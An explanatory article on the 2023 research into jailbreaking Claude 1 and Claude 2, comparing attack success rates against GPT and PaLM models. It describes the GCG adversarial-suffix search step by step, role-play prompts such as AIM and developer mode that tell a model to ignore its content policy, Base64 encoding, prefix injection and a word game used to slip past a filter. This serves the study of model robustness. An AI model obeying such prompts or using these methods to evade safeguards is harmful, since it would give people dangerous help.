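# How well Claude 1 and Claude 2 resisted jailbreaks and adversarial attacks

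## The Claude models of 2023 and how attacks on them are measured

Claude is a family of large language models from Anthropic, an American company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. People use Claude as a chatbot, and businesses build it into their products through an API, which lets their software send it prompts. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In 2023, several research groups tried jailbreaks on Claude and rival models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and found that the jailbreaks worked less often on Claude, especially Claude 2. The measured difference depends on which version of Claude the groups attacked and what they counted as a successful jailbreak.

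### The versions

Anthropic launched two models on 14 March 2023. *Introducing Claude* (Anthropic, 2023) describes Claude as the high-performance model and Claude Instant as lighter, cheaper and much faster. Claude 1.3 came out on 18 April. Anthropic called it "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks", according to McKay's *Anthropic Releases Safer, Improved Version of AI Assistant Claude*. Anthropic also said that crowdworkers preferred v1.3 two to one for coding and for following precise instructions, but McKay reports no figures for the claim about attacks. Claude 2 followed in July and Claude 2.1 in November. The dates below are from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude*.

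| Model | Release | Context window |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 March 2023 | 9,000 tokens |
| Claude v1.3 | 18 April 2023 | 9,000 tokens; 100,000 from 11 May |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 100,000 tokens |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 200,000 tokens |

The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, measured in tokens, which are fragments of text usually a few characters long. A window of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words. Engadget's *Anthropic releases Claude 2, a more capable, less gullible AI chatbot* gives 9,000 tokens as the limit of the previous version, but by the wiki's dates Anthropic had already raised that limit two months before Claude 2's release. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, the company trained Claude 2 for a window of 200,000 tokens but supported only 100,000 at launch. The long window later made a new kind of attack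 possible, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* demonstrates on Claude 2.0.

Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 were more alike than their version numbers suggest. According to DailyAI, Sandy Banerjee of Anthropic conceded to reporters that Claude 2 was an optimised version of Claude 1.3. Claude 2.1 was not a new base model either, and Anthropic describes it as similar to Claude 2 in most respects apart from a longer context window, greater honesty and some new functions. If two versions respond very differently to the same attack, the cause is therefore more likely to be changes in safety training, or in the software around the model, than a wholly different model.

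Researchers used the names of Claude models loosely. The best-known attack study of 2023, by Zou and colleagues, gives results for "Claude-1", but the model they tested was claude-instant-1, the cheaper and faster one. "Claude 2" and "Claude 2.0" are the same model. Plain "Claude" is the least informative label, because the API did not always lead to the same model. McKay reports that API customers began to reach v1.3 directly when it came out. Customers could fix their software to one version, but even then the model might change. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile for companies thinking of buying Claude, points out that Anthropic periodically updated its services to stop misuses it had identified, and that these updates might include subtle changes to the model. A jailbreak could therefore stop working within months even if the model's name stayed the same.

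Anthropic also kept revising the smaller model. The Decoder's *Claude Instant 1.2 shows notable gains in math, coding, reasoning, and safety* reports that Anthropic promised better resistance to jailbreaking in the August 2023 version, so a result for claude-instant-1 may not hold for Claude Instant 1.2, let alone for Claude 2.

### How Anthropic taught Claude to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. This training doesn't teach it to refuse requests. A model at this stage will answer someone who asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi network, an example from TIME's account of how Anthropic made Claude 2. Safety training comes afterwards, and for Claude 2 it had two main parts.

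One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI also used. The model answers a question, a person judges how helpful the answer is and whether it could do harm, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones rated well. The method needs many human judgements, and some of the people making them must read a lot of unpleasant text.

Anthropic's own researchers developed the other part, Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of that judging using a list of written principles called the constitution. Some of the principles draw on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and one is to choose the response "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security". In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using the principles, and rewrites it. In the wifi example, the criticism is that the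 intrusion would be illegal and unethical, and the model declines to help in its rewritten answer. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on many of these rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Those choices serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as human ratings do. Credo AI describes the rewards behind the finished Claude as a combination of human and AI annotations.

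The description of Claude's training cannot establish whether Constitutional AI, the most visible difference between Claude and its competitors, explains why Claude resisted attacks better. Human and AI feedback pushed the same model in the same direction, and Anthropic added red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model so that its developer can find failures and train against them. Anthropic made one of its collections of red-team attacks free to other developers, who downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times. A refusal can also come from a filter, a separate check that blocks prompts or replies regardless of what the model would do, and from outside it looks like the model's own refusal.

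Resistance to jailbreaks also has to be weighed against usefulness, because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told TIME that the company made several versions of Claude 2 with the balance between helpfulness and harm in mind, then chose the one that best met its needs.

### Kinds of attack

An attacker's options depend first on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt would alter the probability of a particular reply. A program can use the gradients to search for a prompt that works. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Every outside attack on Claude in 2023 was black-box, because Anthropic never released the weights and outsiders could reach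 the model only through the website and the API.

Without gradients, an attacker can still write a jailbreak by hand, or build an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and send the finished prompt to Claude unchanged. Researchers call the second method a transfer attack and the open model the surrogate model. If a transfer attack fails, Claude may be robust or may just be unlike the surrogate, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

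An adaptive attack avoids that ambiguity because the attacker chooses or adjusts it according to how the target responds. The attacks on Claude 2.1 in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), for example, include a prompt carried over from GPT-4 and an attack that uses prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of Claude's reply. Prefilling was a natural choice because Anthropic's API allowed it. Security researchers usually put more trust in a defence that has survived adaptive attacks, because real attackers do not give up after one fixed prompt.

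### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Suppose researchers wrap 100 harmful requests in the same jailbreak and send them to Claude. A judge finds that 12 of the replies comply, so the attack success rate is 12%. The researchers then try two more jailbreaks on the same requests. One works on 9 requests and the other on 5, with no overlap among the three jailbreaks. Each jailbreak alone has a rate of 12% or less, but if the researchers count a request as broken when any of the three works, the rate is 26%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a comparison between Claude and GPT-4 means little unless both models were tested on the same requests with the same number of tries.

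An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the replies are judged. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of handwritten attacks, sorts the replies of Claude v1.3 into bad, good and unclear. One of its attacks puts the request into ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Only 3% of the replies were bad, 6% were good and 91% were unclear. Claude v1.3 also failed on a harmless prompt in the same cipher, so it probably could not read the text. Counting only the bad replies as successes gives a success rate of 3%. If every reply other than a recognisable refusal had counted as a success, the rate could have been as high as 94%.

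*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) includes a judge that looks for a fixed list of refusal phrases and scores a reply as a success if it contains none of them and runs to at least 50 characters. The paper acknowledges known defects in this rule and reports it only for comparison. Its main judge is a language model that reads the content and has a separate label for confused replies. A reply with some harmful content and heavy caveats could still be scored either way, and the paper counts it as a success. Language models also make mistakes as judges. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* warns that GPT-4, its judge, gave multiple false positives on one of the models under attack.

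Studies also differ in their choice of prompts. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) tested six chatbots on 939 risky questions without jailbreaks, and three annotators agreed on which replies were harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies out of 939 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 1.5% |
| Claude | 16 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Vicuna | 52 | 5.5% |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 9.1% |

Claude was about as safe as ChatGPT on plain questions and only slightly safer than GPT-4. If Claude did much better than both under attack, a general reluctance to say harmful things would not fully explain the difference.

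A test set made of strong jailbreaks can make any model look weak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without an extra filter. That figure doesn't show that the later model was easier to break than Claude v1.3, because the prompts were different and attackers had learned a great deal by then.

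### Anthropic's own evidence

Anthropic's main safety claim for Claude 2, made in its release-day announcement *Claude 2* (2023), was that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses compared to Claude 1.3". The figure comes from an internal red-teaming evaluation, in which an automated test scored each model's replies to a large set of harmful prompts and staff regularly checked the results by hand. The claim presumably means that Claude 2 gave half as many harmful replies, but the announcement gives no rates, so the fall could have been from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. That difference would matter a lot to an attacker.

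The model card, the technical document that Anthropic published alongside Claude 2, has something closer to an attack success rate. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks from the internet, and judged its response harmful in four cases, or 1.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%, even if the 328 prompts were a fair sample of what attackers send. They probably were not, since developers have had the chance to train against jailbreaks that are already common online. Gizmodo's reporter tried a few classic tricks on Claude 2 and none worked, but the reporter could not get it to write a poem either.

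Credo AI reports a less favorable result from the same model card: people who compared the models' answers found Claude 2 substantially more helpful and honest than Claude 1.3 but marginally less harmless. TIME described the tests of lying and harmful content as having "mixed results". This need not conflict with the red-teaming result, because the comparison measures which answers people find less harmful, while the red-teaming evaluation scores replies to prompts chosen for being harmful. Claude 2 could have become better at resisting harmful prompts and also a little less cautious in its other answers. The launch announcement did not mention the lower harmlessness rating.

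None of this compares Claude with ChatGPT or GPT-4. Credo AI notes that Anthropic mostly tested its models on internal datasets and against earlier versions of Claude, and that outsiders often could not reproduce the tests. Anthropic says that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also examined its systems for dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves, and that Stanford's HELM project ran them through a broad set of benchmarks. These evaluations tested what the models could do, not whether a jailbreak could make them comply, so any evidence that Claude resisted jailbreaks better than its rivals has to come from the independent attack studies.

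Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 2 acknowledged that "no model is immune from jailbreaks", and Amodei said in Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic announces the second major release of its Claude large language model* (2023) that "if you attack it all day, you can probably jailbreak it." The model card's figure makes that plausible. If every attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − (324/328)^100, or about 71%. Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that fails once will often fail again, which lowers the probability, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

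## Adversarial suffixes built on open models and tried on Claude

Some of Anthropic's 328 test prompts for Claude 2 were jailbreaks that people had written and shared online. Sixteen days after Claude 2 came out, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes a way to generate jailbreaks by computer. They used open models to search for adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models. For 87% of the requests, at least one suffix got GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to comply. For Claude 2, the figure was 2%. Claude Instant, Anthropic's smaller model, did no better than GPT-4.

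According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already broken Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. It worked, which the team had not expected. Wang's co-author Matt Fredrikson said they had never planned to attack commercial chatbots.

A month earlier, it was unclear whether automated attacks could break safety-trained chat models. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that existing attacks had little success, which could mean either that the models were robust or that the attacks were too weak to expose their flaws. To tell which, the paper proposes using brute force to find a prompt that produces some rare output, then checking whether the attack can find such a prompt in the same search space. If the attack misses a prompt that is known to exist, its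 failures are weak evidence that a model is robust. Low success rates on Claude could also reflect weak attacks rather than a robust model.

### How the search works

Zou and colleagues call their search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It needs white-box access, so they ran it on open models, mainly Vicuna, a chatbot trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its reply by agreeing, with "Sure, here's" and a restatement of the harmful request. A model that has started this way tends to go on to answer. The attacker has to write only this opening, called the target, and does not need to know what a full answer would contain.

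The search tries to minimise a number called the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce the target:

L(s) = −log p(target | request + s)

Here s is the suffix and p is the probability that the model's reply begins with the target. The model writes one token at a time, so p is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, then p is 0.02 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 3.91. If p were 1, the loss would be 0.

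The suffixes in the study were 20 tokens long. Vicuna has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 640,000 ways to change a single token of the suffix, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. GCG narrows them down:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions and uses it to estimate how the loss would change if another token took that place.
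2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens that look best, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the exact loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The estimate in step 1 relies on the fact that a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, then replacing the old token with a new one changes the loss by approximately

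(embedding of new token − embedding of old token) · g

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This approximation is good for very small changes, but replacing a whole token is a large change, so the estimate can be badly wrong. That is why GCG checks the exact loss in step 3.

In a toy example of one step, the vocabulary has four words, *apple*, *brick*, *cloud* and *drum*, and the suffix has two positions. The current suffix is "apple apple", which gives the target a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 3.91. The embeddings are (0, 0) for *apple*, (2, 1) for *brick*, (1, 2) for *cloud* and (−1, 1) for *drum*. The gradient is (−1, 0.4) at the first position and (0.4, −0.7) at the second. For *brick* in the first position, the estimated change in loss is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.4 = −1.6. The search shortlists the best two words for each position and tests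 three of the four resulting swaps.

| New suffix | Estimated change in loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| brick apple | −1.6 | Tested: probability 0.03, loss 3.51 |
| cloud apple | −0.2 | Shortlisted, but not picked for testing |
| drum apple | +1.4 | Not shortlisted |
| apple brick | +0.1 | Not shortlisted |
| apple cloud | −1.0 | Tested: probability 0.10, loss 2.30 |
| apple drum | −1.1 | Tested: probability 0.01, loss 4.61 |

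"Apple cloud" scores best in the exact test, making the target five times as likely as before, although the gradient had ranked "brick apple" first. The search keeps "apple cloud", calculates new gradients and repeats the process.

GCG takes most of its method from *AutoPrompt* (2020), which used the same kind of gradient estimate to build prompts that draw factual knowledge out of language models. AutoPrompt tests token swaps at one position at a time, while GCG draws them from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues describe their changes as minor, but they made a large difference on Llama 2, Meta's open chatbot. A single GCG suffix worked on 84% of 100 requests that were not used in the search, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna, both methods reached 98%.

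Searching for a suffix takes much more computation than writing a jailbreak by hand. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) puts the search at about 256,000 queries to the model (500 steps of 512 queries each) and roughly 90 minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip. But the attacker runs the search on their own copy of an open model and can then try the suffix on Claude with one message.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

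A suffix that works for only one request on one model isn't much use against Claude. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests at once, and on more than one model. The loss becomes a sum:

L(s) = Σₘ Σᵢ −log pₘ(targetᵢ | requestᵢ + s)

where m runs over the models and i over the requests. Each request has its own target, but they all share the suffix. Before adding up the gradients, GCG limits the size of each one, which keeps a single request from dominating the choice of swaps. It also starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on those it already has. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than working on all 25 from the start.

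Adding up gradients across models is simple if the models divide text into the same tokens, as the two sizes of Vicuna do. Claude's tokens did not have to match theirs, because Claude received the finished suffix as ordinary text. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes could work even on models that split text completely differently.

The researchers made three suffixes for the main test. Two came from separate runs on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. The third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another family of open chatbots, so it had to work on four models. They reasoned that a suffix that works on several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

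### The test requests

The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a test set that Zou and colleagues built for the study. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make a model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The researchers tried only the instructions on Claude. These cover subjects such as cybercrime, identity theft, violence and disinformation.

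A language model wrote most of the instructions in AdvBench. The researchers wrote 50 by hand, showed five at a time to a version of Vicuna without safety training, and asked it for ten more. The resulting set is repetitive. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports 24 slight variations on one request about bombs among the 520 instructions in the released version. A suffix that works on one of these will probably work on many of the others, so a test on several hundred AdvBench requests contains fewer independent trials than requests.

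### What the suffixes did to Claude

Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on 388 requests that they had not used in the search. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. The paper labels the Claude Instant column "Claude-1".

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
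| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna-and-Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

For the last row, the researchers tried the three suffixes and the joined version on each request, stopping at the first success. This worked on about 8 of the 388 requests for Claude 2, 182 for GPT-4 and 336 for GPT-3.5. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%), but the same figure for Claude 2.

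Claude Instant's results show that a low transfer rate can be misleading. The two Vicuna suffixes succeeded only 10 times in 388 (2.6%), and on those alone Claude Instant would have looked almost as robust as Claude 2. But the suffix that also used Guanaco succeeded 146 times. With all the suffixes, the total was 186, four more than for GPT-4.

The study can't establish that Guanaco made the difference, because only one suffix came from the four-model search and suffixes from the same procedure can differ a lot. For *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), researchers built 1,200 GCG suffixes on one small open model, tried them on 741 harmful requests and found that they varied in how many requests they worked on. The Guanaco run may have happened to produce a good suffix for Claude Instant. The same suffix raised the rate on Claude 2 only from 0.0% to 1.8%, so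 Claude 2 was much harder to break than Claude Instant with these suffixes. However, three suffixes were too few to rule out a weakness specific to Claude 2.

An attacker who stopped the search earlier might also have done better on some of the commercial models, although the paper does not report how much better on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues chose the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps. In the run with Vicuna and Guanaco, success on black-box models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models kept improving, because the suffix was becoming too specialised to those models.

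Joining the suffixes together greatly raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5, barely changed it on Claude Instant and lowered it on the other three models. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long string and responded with a request for clarification, which counts as a failed attack even though it is not a refusal.

### How fair the comparison was

Neither Claude model complied with any of the 388 requests without an attack (first row of the table), so every later success must be due to the suffixes. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the plain requests, and with 13.1% when the prompt only told it to start with "Sure, here's". Measured against plain requests, the suffixes increased compliance more for Claude Instant (47.9 percentage points) than for GPT-4 (38.9) or Claude 2 (2.1).

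Zou and colleagues tested PaLM 2 under harsher conditions than the GPT and Claude models. For the GPT and Claude models, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero and took one reply per prompt. PaLM 2 gave harmful replies more often at its default settings, so they kept those settings, sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any reply complied. In the last row of the table, PaLM 2 therefore had up to 32 chances to fail on each request, while Claude 2 had at most four.

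The better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 31.7% of requests to PaLM 2 over eight replies per request. If every request were equally easy to break, the rate for a single reply would be 1 − (1 − 0.317)^(1/8), or about 4.7%. If the suffix always worked on some requests and never on others, the single-reply rate would still be 31.7%. The true rate lies between these two figures. It would still be higher than Claude 2's 0.0%, but the gap could be much smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is unaffected because they, like Claude, had only one reply per request.

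The way the researchers identified successes may also have caused errors. The paper counts any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, and says that deciding this may require human judgement. The researchers' published code, as Robey and colleagues describe it, uses a simpler rule that only checks replies against a list of refusal phrases. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with the majority view of three expert annotators on 100 replies. The rule agreed with the majority 80% of the time, but it wrongly counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 16% of the real jailbreaks. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that judging by stock phrases gave much higher success rates than having GPT-4o read the replies.

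False alarms can't have added much to Claude 2's rate, since there were only about eight successes. Missed jailbreaks are the greater concern. The list for commercial models includes single words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that gave harmful instructions and then warned that using them was illegal would count as a refusal. If Claude 2 added such warnings more often than its rivals, the rule would have made it look safer than it was. The paper does not break down Claude's replies in a way that would show whether this happened, although later tests with a different judge also found very low rates.

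### Attempts to repeat the result

The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods a few days before publication, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times. The companies could block the specific suffixes, but the researchers knew of no way to prevent all such attacks. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said that the company was researching ways to stop them and that "there is more work to be done."

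Robey and colleagues repeated part of the test about two months later, with a single trial. They also tried suffixes built on Llama 2. Chao and colleagues ran a different version of the test with newer models, including Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1.

| Test, with the model used to build the suffixes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant or "Claude-1" | Claude 2 or 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
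| Robey and colleagues, Vicuna | 28.7% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Robey and colleagues, Llama 2 | 16.6% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Chao and colleagues, Vicuna | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The attack's success rate on Claude stayed low in all of these tests, but later tests did not reproduce the high rate on GPT-4. Robey and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched GPT-4 against the suffixes. The patch could have been simple, since they found on open models that changing about a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring its success rate below 1%. If OpenAI did patch GPT-4, Claude 2's large lead over it on this attack lasted only a couple of months, while its lead over GPT-3.5 lasted longer.

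The 0% success rate that Chao and colleagues reported comes from only about 56 attempts. They built a separate suffix for each of 100 requests and transferred only those that had worked on Vicuna. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. But they judged replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, so their result doesn't depend on a list of refusal phrases.

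Neither group reports testing the suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco together, so these studies did not check the most worrying figure for Claude, the 37.6% on Claude Instant. The low rates in the later tests do not contradict that figure, because Zou and colleagues also found a low rate with suffixes built on Vicuna alone.

Suffixes built on one model often fail on other models, regardless of the developer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) built suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies compared with plain requests. The average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three on human or AI preferences between answers, broadly as Anthropic trained Claude. Even suffixes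 built on Llama 2 13B itself raised its rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues' results make Claude 2's low rate look less unusual, although they did not test Claude. They reproduced the successful transfer to GPT-3.5, which made it an exception compared with these open models, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Training on preferences can't fully explain why suffixes transfer poorly to some models, since OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 that way too.

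Low transfer rates have since become common among leading models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports tests of GCG suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. This attack was somewhat different because it hid the harmful instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Fewer than 2% of the attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, while the best suffix reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other Qwen models were much more vulnerable, at roughly 22% to 36%. These numbers are specific to GCG, and *Claudini* (2026) compares newer search methods that reach lower losses.

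### The word game that worked on Claude 2

Zou and colleagues got Claude 2 to produce a harmful answer in a demonstration outside the main test. They first played a simple word game with it that set up substitutes for key terms in the request. Then they sent the request using those substitutes, with a suffix added. They suspected that the game helped the request get past a filter in Claude's chat interface, which would mean that some of the resistance came from outside the model.

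The paper presents this as an anecdote, with no success rate for the word game and no report of whether the game would have worked without the suffix. The example therefore shows that Claude 2 could be jailbroken, but not how easily or how much the suffix contributed.

One of the researchers took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all of them then succeeded, often after a change as small as asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions". The researchers did not repeat this on all the commercial models, and they report no such figure for Claude 2. Its 2.1% is therefore the success rate for fixed strings attached to fixed requests, without manual adjustments such as the word game after a refusal.

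## Handwritten jailbreaks: role-play failed, combined and encoded prompts worked

People were writing jailbreaks by hand well before Zou and colleagues generated them by computer. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. In spring 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley tested role-play prompts like this and many other handwritten attacks on Claude v1.3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for their paper *Jailbroken*. The role-play prompts almost never worked on Claude, but prompts that combined several simple tricks worked on more than 80% of requests, about as often as on GPT-4.

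### Two ways for safety training to fail

The researchers had two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work, and they used both to design new attacks.

They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose someone asks which tools they need to cut down a stop sign, and tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. That instruction is harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the opening. Refusals rarely follow such openings in the text the model originally learned from, so it tends to go on and answer. GCG relies on the same tendency, but here the attacker simply asks for the opening. The researchers call this prefix injection, and it worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the opening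 was just "Hello!".

The second hypothesis is mismatched generalization. A model learns from an enormous variety of text before safety training, which covers far fewer kinds of prompt, so it may have skills that safety training didn't cover. One example is reading Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it when the question was encoded in Base64.

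### The experiment

The study covers 30 methods, including the plain request as a baseline and several deliberately weakened attacks for comparison. One method changes the system prompt, a separate set of instructions that Claude v1.3 did not have, so Claude faced 28 attacks besides the baseline. Four of the attacks were popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks.

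The main test used 32 harmful requests. Half were the examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, and the researchers adapted the other half from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The two companies had used examples like these to guide their safety training, so their models should have been difficult to jailbreak on these requests.

For a larger test, GPT-4 wrote 500 more requests. The researchers removed near-duplicates and anything that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317. They ran only the three strongest attacks from the main test on this set. They did not look at the requests until they had collected the results, so they could not have tailored the attacks to them.

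The researchers tested Claude between 2 and 6 May 2023, about two weeks after v1.3 came out, and labelled every reply by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was harmful and on topic. They did not grade the replies for accuracy, so some of the successes below might have been of little use to an attacker, although they say successful attacks often produced informative-looking answers.

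### Role-play prompts

All four prompts from Jailbreak Chat involve role-play. AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") tells the model to play an immoral character and to put the character's name before each unsafe answer. The two developer-mode prompts tell the model to ignore its content policy, and Evil Confidant tells it to play a character without remorse. The researchers replaced mentions of ChatGPT and OpenAI in the prompts with Claude and Anthropic. The table gives the prompts' success rates on the 32 requests.

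| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |

The text of *Jailbroken* reports a 0% success rate on Claude for all role-play attacks, but its results show three successes for the role-play prompt that includes a rant. This prompt tells the model to complain about the request and then drop the complaint, so the model can object and still answer.

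With only 32 attempts, an observed success rate of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. But AIM also failed on all 317 held-out requests to Claude, so its true success rate on requests like these was probably below 1%. With GPT-4, it worked on 86% of the same requests.

The choice of prompts gave Claude an advantage, because the prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, where visitors voted on how well each one worked on ChatGPT. Someone who put the same effort into role-play prompts for Claude might have found one that worked.

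This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts written for ChatGPT often work on other models. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of one site had labelled about 90% of its jailbreaks as meant for GPT-3.5. The researchers tried 55 prompts from the most common families on six models, none of them Claude. The best prompt for each model worked at least 91% of the time, even on PaLM 2 and open models from other developers.

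Another explanation is that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. *Jailbroken* cites Anthropic's documents as evidence for this, and Claude refused even a harmless question when it was placed inside the AIM or Evil Confidant role-play prompts. But Claude also resisted some attacks that involve no role-play. Asking for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude, and prefix injection also failed completely on Claude. Training against role-play is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's whole lead.

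### Later tests of popular jailbreaks

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares many attacks and models, did test Claude with jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected. It inserted harmful requests into a fixed set of the collected templates.

| Model | Success rate of the templates |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 24.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 2.8% |
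| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 2.6% |
| Claude 1 | 2.4% |
| Claude 2 | 0.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.3% |

Claude 1 resisted jailbreaks much better than OpenAI's June models, but only slightly better than the November models. Claude 2 still did better than the November models, though all these jailbreak success rates are low enough that the difference would matter little to someone looking for a reliable jailbreak.

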